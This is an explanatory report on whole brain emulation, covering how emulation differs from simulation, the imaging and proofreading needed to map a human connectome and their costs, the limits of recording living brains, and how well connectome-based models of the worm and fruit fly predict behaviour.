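# Whole brain emulation: what simulating a human brain would and would not enable

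## What is a whole brain emulation, and how does it differ from other brain models?

A whole brain emulation, informally called an "upload", is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings, neuron by neuron, and so behaves as the brain does for the same reasons. Most of the field's definitions go back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. Nobody has done this for a human being, and no model of any animal's brain is yet fully accurate. Researchers run many other kinds of brain model, a few with as many neurons as a human brain, and writers often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably for all of them.

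### The biology in brief

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a long fibre called the axon. The signal is partly chemical and partly electrical, as Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* explains. Molecules called neurotransmitters reach receptors on a dendrite and open channels in the cell's membrane. Ions flow through these channels and change the cell's electric charge. If the change passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon and releases neurotransmitter onto the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse, and its strength is how much the first neuron influences the second. Some synapses make the second neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely.

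Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times. The wiring also changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A frequently used synapse may release more neurotransmitter for a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Over longer periods, the receiving cell adds or removes receptors, new synapses grow, and old ones disappear. The brain learns and remembers through these changes.

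The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains and calculated that so small a sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Synapse counts are even rougher. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, for the cortex alone. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses 170 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and other estimates go as high as a thousand trillion. About 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses is precise enough for this report. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and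 the worm *C. elegans*, the smallest animal studied in this field, has about 300 neurons.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing one machine's low-level functions on another. A laptop that emulates an old games console can run games the emulator's programmer never saw, because it reproduces the operations of the console's processor. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics only the outward results.

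Their strict version is short enough to give in full. Let a system have an internal state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that depends on the present state and the input I, and let a function g turn the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same as the system's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition rules out a model whose outputs match only because someone chose G to make them match.

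If an emulation had to match the original brain exactly, no model could qualify. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard. Brains are noisy, and if a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its course is practically indistinguishable from one the original brain might have taken. An emulation of a person would then do things the person might well have done, but it would not predict what the person will do on a particular day.

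The current reference work, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), keeps the distinction. It defines an emulation as a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, down to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". Modellers have to choose a level because no model copies everything. The games emulator reproduces the console's stored bits but not the currents in its transistors, which works because the logic does not depend on the fine detail of the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They say it fails in fluid turbulence, because nobody can predict the large movements without computing the small ones. Whether the brain has a level below which detail stops mattering is an empirical question, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it has none. Most experts at the 2007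 workshop behind their roadmap guessed that the level lies between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell.

Emulating a brain in this sense requires little understanding of it. The builders need an inventory of the parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If those are right, memory and reasoning should emerge even if no one can explain how. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders need some theory to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

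### The diary

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. Suppose someone asks it about a dog that the family kept when the writer was six, which the diary never mentions. The model has no record of the dog, only regularities in how this person writes, so it will most likely generate a name and a story in the right tone.

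An emulation would process the question as the writer's brain does. The words would arrive as a pattern of spikes, the spikes would spread through the copied synapses, and if those synapses still held a trace of the dog, the activity would revive it. If the writer had forgotten the dog, the copy would lack the trace too, and the emulation would report that it did not remember. (It would presumably also inherit any false memories the writer had.)

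The difference arises because a diary captures far less information about a brain than a scan does. Writing 300 words every day for fifty years produces about 5.5 million words, or some 30 megabytes of text. The memo on the AI transition estimates that a scan of a human brain must extract a few petabytes of wiring information, roughly a hundred million times as much. Many different brains could have written the same diary, and the text is not enough to determine which one did.

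A developer could train the language model to admit ignorance. That answer would be right if the person had forgotten the dog, but the model still couldn't describe a dog that the person remembered and the diary left out. The two systems might agree completely on any subject the diary covers, so a tester could distinguish them only by asking about other subjects.

The example assumes that the memory is stored in something the emulation copies. Most neuroscientists think it is. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by neurons' connections and the strengths of their synapses. The respondents reached no consensus on which specific features matter, or at what scale. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman,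 2019) found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof was still missing. An emulation too coarse to include the true storage site would contain no more information about the dog than the language model does.

### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum that a model must contain to count as an emulation, and they call a model that meets it a minimal brain emulation. The table sets their criteria beside the fuller detail they describe for more ambitious models. A point neuron is a model that treats the cell as one unit and ignores the shape of its branches. A compartment model divides the cell into several electrically distinct parts. A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which.

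| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Fuller detail |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all in the brain | The whole body's |
| Wiring | An accurate connectome, down to single synapses | The same |
| Cell types | Some diversity | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Model of each neuron | Point neuron | Compartment model |
| Timing | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |
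| Plasticity | Not among the criteria | Full, with growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | Not among the criteria | Several interacting systems with feedback |

The meaning of "approximately all" has changed between versions of the report. An earlier version required 90 percent of the neurons, while the latest, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires at least 95 percent of them, across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The best-known model of the fruit fly's brain contains a little over 127,000 of its roughly 140,000 neurons, about 91 percent, so it meets only the earlier requirement. Even the new requirement is loose for a human brain, where the missing 5 percent would be about 4.3 billion neurons. A model could leave out entire groups of dopamine-releasing cells and still meet it.

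Today's largest brain models fail the wiring criterion. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a model with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. (A digital twin is a model fitted to one individual's data and used for prediction.) Its wiring comes from MRI and similar scans, which average over thousands of neurons or more at a time, so none of its synapses corresponds to a known synapse in a real brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, discusses a 2024 run at this scale by researchers at Fudan University. He says the team extrapolated the entire wiring diagram from an MRI scan of one author's brain and reduced the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, five to ten times too few. By the report's definitions, this is a simulation rather than an emulation, regardless of the number of neurons.

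A model could also meet all the minimal criteria and still be badly wrong. If a model had a flawless human connectome but random synapse strengths, it would have every neuron, the correct connections and fine enough timing, yet its activity would bear no resemblance to thought. The criteria concern what a model contains, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how closely its predictions match measurements from the living animal. Researchers can estimate faithfulness by comparing the model with recordings they didn't use to build it, or by connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body and observing its behavior. The field has no agreed standard for these tests.

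*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) proposes a stricter list for "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds compartment models, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. A model with all of these components would still need the same tests.

### Whose brain, and can it learn?

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible levels of success in brain emulation, and two of these levels matter throughout this subject. A "species generic" emulation, or generic emulation for short, shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. At the higher level, a personal emulation's activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and the emulation retains most of that brain's memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, people who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside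 the further questions of whether a personal emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because no single brain is likely to yield enough data and builders will pool measurements from many. If memories are stored in an individual's particular synapses, pooling the data would lose them. A generic human emulation might be able to learn a language, but it would not have any individual's childhood memories.

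The other distinction is whether an emulation's synapses can change over time. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network and then fix its connection strengths, or weights, before using it. In a brain, synapses change as they are used. A frozen-weights emulation has synapses that cannot change, so it can respond but cannot learn or form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that most demonstrations so far are of this kind, and that a frozen emulation's behaviour might remain plausible for seconds or minutes but no longer. Researchers understand the biophysics of a neuron's responses over milliseconds well, but they understand much less about the molecular machinery behind changes that take hours or days.

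The two distinctions are independent. A frozen personal emulation could describe the dog but would not remember the conversation afterwards, while a generic emulation that learns would start without a personal history but could acquire one. Claims about "a human brain emulation" often do not specify which kind is meant, and the published standards do not settle it. A frozen model of a human brain could satisfy the 2025 minimal criteria but would fall short of the 2008 generic rung, which includes the capacity to learn. Careful readers disagree about what a given forecast covers. The memo interprets Schons as predicting something close to a frozen, generic emulation, although his essay lists plasticity among the components that any viable emulation must have.

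### The three tasks

To build any of these, researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the wiring of a brain after death, and construct a model that combines the two, adjusting its many unknown parameters until its behaviour fits the recordings. Sandberg and Bostrom instead divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model, and did not list recording from living tissue as a main capability. Zanichelli and colleagues include it because a wiring map alone does not show how often neurons fire, in what patterns, or how their synapses behave. This requirement is hard to meet for a human brain. Fixed tissue can be imaged over years, but no existing method can record every neuron in a living brain of any species, and the human brain is the largest that anyone proposes to emulate.

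## What would have to be measured in a human brain, and what would that take?

The wiring of a human brain is easier to measure than its activity, but mapping it is far beyond the ability of any existing laboratory because it requires following extremely thin fibres over long distances. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide and that the thinnest axons measure about 50 nanometres. Some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord. Researchers want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, so that they don't confuse one fibre with its neighbour. A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres.

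### From a fixed brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers first fix the brain by pumping chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as it dies, which preserves the brain's structure. They then remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes stand out.

A diamond knife then cuts the tissue into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Alternatively, an ion beam shaves 5 to 20 nanometres off the surface at a time, and the microscope photographs each fresh surface. At 20 nanometres per slice, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images, and a few lost or folded sections can interrupt the tracing. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated that one automated machine of a widely used type would need more than eight years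 to section a single mouse brain.

The fastest commercial electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million.

Software then aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same cell. One common program, a flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it has filled the cell. It can mistakenly split one neuron into fragments or merge two neurons into one. Both errors corrupt the wiring diagram. For example, if a fragment of axon is not attached to a cell body, researchers can't tell which neuron is sending the signal.

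People have to find and correct these mistakes, a task called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) call this labour the current bottleneck in scaling up electron-microscope connectomes. Proofreading made up most of the cost in the best-known estimate for a mouse, published in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. As Schons recounts it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, while proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. The whole project might take 17 years.

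### Expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so connectomics has relied on electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers anchor the tissue's proteins to a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue's structure with heat and chemicals, and add water. The gel swells and moves the proteins apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction.

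Until recently, nobody could trace every neuron in a block of tissue using a light microscope. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) did so in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, with a method they call LICONN. They expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold using three interlocking gels, stained all its protein, and imaged it with a standard light microscope. Imaging about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue took 6.5 hours.

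To check the tracing, they used mice in which a few neurons make a fluorescent protein that showed their true paths. Two people who could not see the fluorescence traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in total, and took one wrong turn. They also identified 259 of 289 dendritic spines. One error is too few to give a reliable rate, but if it is representative, tracing a 10-centimetre axon would produce more than a hundred errors, so the traces still need proofreading.

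| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel size, in original tissue | 4 × 4 × 33 nm in the largest human sample | About 10 × 10 × 26 nm |
| Average speed of one microscope | 100–200 million voxels per second (91 beams) | 17 million voxels per second |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Molecules | Very few, since images are grey | Selected proteins, in the same images as the wiring |
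| Main risk to the tissue | Lost, folded or warped sections | Uneven swelling and damaged gels |

Electron microscopy is still faster per machine, has been used for much longer, and has produced every complete connectome so far. Its main weakness is that it shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about which receptors the synapse contains, and neurons with different receptors respond differently to the same signal. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that mark the sending side of a synapse and others that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory receiving sides. They could also see a protein found in gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells, which are hard to find with electron microscopy. Each extra protein normally requires more staining, so they trained a neural network to predict the locations of some markers from the structural image alone. How many kinds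 of molecule an emulation would need to include is a separate question, but if it needs dozens, images of structure alone won't be enough.

Nobody has tried expansion on anything near the scale of a human brain. Collins and colleagues point out that the brain would be over 3.5 metres long at 24-fold expansion, which another protocol achieves. Technicians would have to cut it into pieces before or after expansion and then match the pieces across every cut.

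### Reducing the proofreading

The largest measured gain comes from software. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues describe a system that Google Research helped develop. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, then tests whether each result has the branching and proportions of a real cell. On the axons in one volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier systems. The team calculated that a proofreader could cover up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

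Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours of proofreading, which would cost about $74 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work. That is far less than $7 billion, but it assumes that the software does as well throughout the brain as it did on one set of high-quality images. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that Google's researchers have since improved PATHFINDER's speed and accuracy by adding synthetic neurons to its training data, but that even a fruit fly brain still takes years of human effort to check and annotate.

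E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its approach, protein barcoding, uses viruses to carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain. Different neurons make different combinations of the proteins, and coloured antibodies reveal each combination in expanded tissue. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even when the section between them is missing. Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give about 33 million combinations. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that in a human brain about 10 million neurons, out of 80 billion, would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would distinguish some of them.

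Getting the genes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, and the proteins must then spread evenly to the far ends of each axon. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the matching of fragments as a proof of concept and say that barcoding cannot yet map a whole brain. Neurons can make the proteins only while they are alive, so a person would have to receive the viruses while living, before their brain could be scanned.

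### What researchers have mapped so far

Researchers have mapped complete connectomes only for very small animals. These include about ten individual *C. elegans* worms, the first in 1986, and the larvae of a fruit fly and a marine worm. A map of an adult female fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024. It required 21 million electron microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

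In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google Research and their collaborators published a connectome, or wiring map, of the entire central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that corresponds to a spinal cord. The map took a decade to complete. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest connectome to date by number of neurons. Other researchers had recently released a connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord, so biologists can now trace signals from the senses to the muscles in both sexes and look for differences between individuals.

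No one has finished a wiring map of a whole vertebrate brain. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which is small and transparent. Schons expected one of the resulting maps to be ready in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as "upcoming". They have released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring of one fish with recordings of the same fish's brain activity. Modellers value this combination highly, and Schons says producing it in zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

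In mice, the largest densely reconstructed sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by 2025 proofreaders had fully corrected about 1,700 of the neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues counted, 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been fully proofread.

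### From a mouse brain to a human one

Since nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, the usual calculation for humans starts from a projection. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels at 10 nanometres. One 91-beam microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to image it, so 20 microscopes would need about four. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger by volume:

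80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

A laboratory would need about 19,000 of these microscopes running day and night to finish in ten years. Only a handful of facilities in the world have even several comparable ones.

The projection is probably optimistic. Collins and colleagues instead worked from the speeds of particular microscopes. The 61-beam microscope that imaged the human sample took 326 days to image one cubic millimetre, and at that pace a human brain would take over a million microscope-years. That microscope had fewer beams than the newest model and took finer images. A cheaper design from Princeton would reduce the total to about 333,000 microscope-years if it reaches its projected speed.

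The images would also be hard to store, but storage looks like the least worrying part of the problem. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a human brain produces 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images, while the world's storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Collins and colleagues assume 18-nanometre voxels and one byte each, which reduces the total to about 0.206 zettabytes. Hard disks for that would still cost $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, but compression software has already shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them noticeably harder to trace.

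Proofreading is a much worse problem. At 40 hours per neuron, 86 billion neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours. Even at PATHFINDER's rate, a human brain would need about 18 billion hours, or nine million people working full time for a year. At $10 an hour, that would cost $180 billion. A mouse connectome becomes affordable even if software leaves a little of the proofreading to people, but a human connectome requires software that does almost all of it.

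Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. It would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

### Why cost estimates differ so much

Published estimates for imaging or mapping a first human brain range from about $4 billion to about $100 billion. Schons gets the higher figure by multiplying the expected cost of a first mouse connectome by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neurons between the two species. He expects the mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars once software does nearly all the proofreading. Imaging costs depend on volume, however, and multiplying by the volume ratio of 2,400 would give well over $200 billion.

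Pricing the 190,000 microscope-years directly also gives about $100 billion, if each microscope costs around $500,000 a year to own and run. That annual cost is near the bottom of the plausible range. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced instrument costs $0.5–10 million to buy and about the same again to maintain over three to five years, which works out to between $200,000 and more than $6 million a year.

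The $4 billion estimate assumes expansion microscopy. LICONN's microscope would take roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already scan voxels about 56 times as fast, but their resolution is too coarse for tracing. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At up to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost about $4 billion.

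Nobody has built this combination. The $4 billion estimate covers only the microscopes, and leaves out the laboratory work on more than a million blocks of tissue, data storage and any proofreading. Each extra round of imaging to detect more proteins would add to the cost. The two estimates differ mainly over whether cheap light microscopes can replace electron microscopes across an entire brain, and neither includes much human proofreading. The $100 billion estimate relies on microscopes that exist, while the $4 billion is better read as what the imaging equipment might cost if expansion microscopy develops as its supporters hope.

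### Why a living brain is harder to record

Chemically fixed brain tissue can be stored, so a laboratory with a large enough budget can make up for slow microscopes by dividing the tissue among thousands of them. But a laboratory recording a living brain has to measure the activity of all its neurons at the same moment, many times a second, without damaging the tissue.

Schons assumes that each neuron must be measured 200 times per second. At that rate, a mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements per second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. The largest recordings today measure about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex roughly once per second. A mouse brain would require about 14,000 times as many measurements per second, and a human brain about 17 million times as many.

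Each method of recording brain activity has physical limits. Electrodes are fast enough to detect individual spikes, but they have to be inserted into the brain. A high-density probe can record from hundreds or thousands of cells near its track, but inserting enough probes to reach every neuron would destroy the tissue. Optical methods use neurons genetically engineered to glow when active. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can image only the outer part of a large brain, and the most common sensors respond to calcium too slowly to separate rapid spikes. Functional MRI covers the whole brain from outside the skull, but it averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind the spikes.

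Recording neural activity is difficult even in tiny animals. The best recordings of a larval zebrafish cover about 80 percent of its brain. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but researchers have recorded about half of them in a worm held still and fewer than a third in one free to crawl. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

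Better cameras and sensors should overcome the limits on recording neural activity in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think the limits in humans are permanent, because every known method loses resolution as it covers more of the brain. If they are right, researchers building a human emulation would have to infer most neurons' activity from the brain's wiring and molecules, and check the results against recordings from a few small regions.

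### Why the scan destroys the brain

The mapping methods would also kill a living person. Fixing the tissue, which is done before any slicing, would be enough to kill the brain. Electron microscopy then requires cutting the whole brain into slices or exposing it one surface at a time, because electrons penetrate only a very thin layer of tissue. Expansion microscopy breaks down the tissue's structure so that it can swell, and neither process can be reversed.

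X-rays penetrate far enough to image several cubic millimetres of tissue in one piece, at a resolution approaching 30 nanometres. But the tissue is already dead, usually contains heavy-metal stains, and absorbs enough radiation to damage it. MRI is safe for living people, but even its finest functional images resolve only about a tenth of a millimetre, which is several thousand times too coarse for tracing axons.

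A scanning team would therefore have one attempt at any particular brain. If the team discovered afterwards that an unlabelled protein mattered, it might be able to restain some of the surviving sections, but it could not recover tissue that the ion beam had milled away. It would also have to finish every recording of the living brain before the scan, because it could not record the neurons firing afterwards.

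## How well do models built from complete animal wiring diagrams work?

Models built from complete wiring diagrams can predict some of how a small animal turns sensation into movement, but none reproduces an animal's whole behaviour. The best results come from the fruit fly. The worm *C. elegans* has far fewer neurons, and researchers mapped its wiring decades earlier, but they still can't reliably predict from that wiring how activity in one neuron will affect the others.

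### The worm: forty years with a connectome

Researchers have tried repeatedly to simulate the worm since John White's group published its connectome in 1986, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. A model of its crawling appeared in 1991. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that make a worm respond to a poke on the head. The team knew which neurons connect but not the cells' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values for these properties that made the simulated worm react like a real one. Other values might have worked equally well, and nobody had the measurements to show which ones a real worm has.

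Two more ambitious projects began around 2011. OpenWorm is an open-source collaboration. Its simulation engine combines models of neurons with a soft body moving through fluid (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). According to the Asterisk essay, the project has made little progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the past decade because the necessary data don't exist. At MIT, David Dalrymple planned to stimulate living worms' neurons with light many thousands of times and record the results. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

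The missing data concern how each connection works. The worm's connectome shows that neuron A forms five synapses onto neuron B, but it doesn't show how strong those synapses are or how much input B needs before it responds. It also doesn't always show whether the synapses excite or inhibit B. For decades, researchers could measure such properties only by patch clamping, which involves attaching a tiny glass electrode to a cell. A skilled experimenter can do this with about three neurons at once.

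The most detailed recent attempt is BAAIWorm, which a team led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It represents 136 of the worm's 302 neurons as compartment models with realistic shapes, and places them in a simulated body with muscles. The team adjusted the model to match electrical recordings from a few types of neuron and the correlations between neurons' activity in living worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards an attractive target much as real worms do. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, suggests that models combining a worm's brain, body and surroundings could replace some slow experiments on living animals. But matching correlations is a weak test of whether a model has the right mechanism, since two neurons may be active together when one drives the other or when a third drives both.

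### How signals actually spread in a worm

A stronger test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for most of the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when active. In each of 113 worms, they stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes and recorded the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them.

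A signal from neuron A can reach neuron C through neuron B, so to compare these responses with the wiring, they needed a prediction that included indirect routes. They built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They then stimulated the model's neurons one at a time, as in the experiment.

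Neuron pairs with stronger responses predicted from the wiring tended to have stronger measured responses, and directly wired neurons were more likely to influence each other than distant ones. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than simply using the average measured response for every pair, which gave an R² below zero (1 means perfect agreement). Many directly connected neurons had no detectable influence on each other, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one.

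Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the connections could explain the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but remained poor, which suggests that some signals travel by routes missing from the connectome.

One such route is the release of small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on cells with the right receptors. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release. Responses in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better, and 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms no longer did. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it in normal worms activated three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond.

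The experiment used immobilised worms whose added genes made them sluggish, and the wiring model relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Randi and colleagues add that signalling by drifting neuropeptides may suit a very small animal better than a large brain. Still, a model built from their measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than every model built from the anatomy.

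### The fruit fly's brain without a body

The fly model published by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, is much simpler than BAAIWorm but covers nearly the whole brain. It contains 127,400 point neurons, all with identical properties. Each has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an incoming signal g, which pushes the voltage up or down. Both fade with time:

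dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms, dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When v exceeds −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, g changes in every neuron it connects to by

±0.275 mV × number of synapses

The sign is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The team assigned the sign based on each neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from the electron microscope images. Under these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act in quick succession.

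Almost every number in the model came from earlier work on flies. The team chose the remaining one, the strength of each synapse (0.275 millivolts), so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Sugar's ability to drive MN9 in the model is therefore partly a result of tuning. The wiring also matters. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, but it fired in every simulation with the real wiring.

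The researchers made chosen sensory neurons in the model fire and recorded which others fired in response. They stimulated the neurons that detect sugar, water and bitter substances, a less understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that trigger grooming. They also activated or silenced individual neurons to see which ones could make MN9 fire and which ones were necessary for it to fire. They then compared the results with experiments on live flies. In many of these, they used light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis.

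| Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types respond to sugar | Correct for 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of these ten types extends the proboscis | Correct for 8 of 10 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types does or does not lift the proboscis | Correct for 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of six neurons reduces the response to water | Correct for 5 of 6 |
| Silencing each of five other neurons does not | Correct for 4 of 5 |

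Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent held. This figure overstates the model's skill because most of the predictions came from the screen of 106 cell types, and most cell types in the fly have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of the 106. Excluding the screen, 84 percent of the model's predictions held. The stronger evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 cell types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

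The model also made some surprising predictions that proved correct. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons attract flies to salt. In the model they inhibited feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both results. In the grooming circuit, two groups of antennal neurons form 103 and 78 synapses, respectively, onto the same target. Only the first group strongly activated the target in the model, although the wiring diagram alone might suggest that both would. The same happened in living flies.

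Most of the simulated neurons stay silent during these tests. Even when sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons respond. Real neurons often fire without any stimulus, but the model's baseline rate is zero, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. Shiu and colleagues think this explains why the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not make the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which would allow the neurons suppressed by that one to fire. The model also omits neuropeptides, differences in cell shape, and electrical gap junctions. It is good evidence that wiring determines much of how flies respond to a few simple stimuli, but it did not test the fly's full behaviour.

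### Eon Systems' fly in a body

On 8 March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), its chief executive called the fly a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". The 2024 study reported the same figure for a brain model without a body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives no separate accuracy test for the embodied fly.

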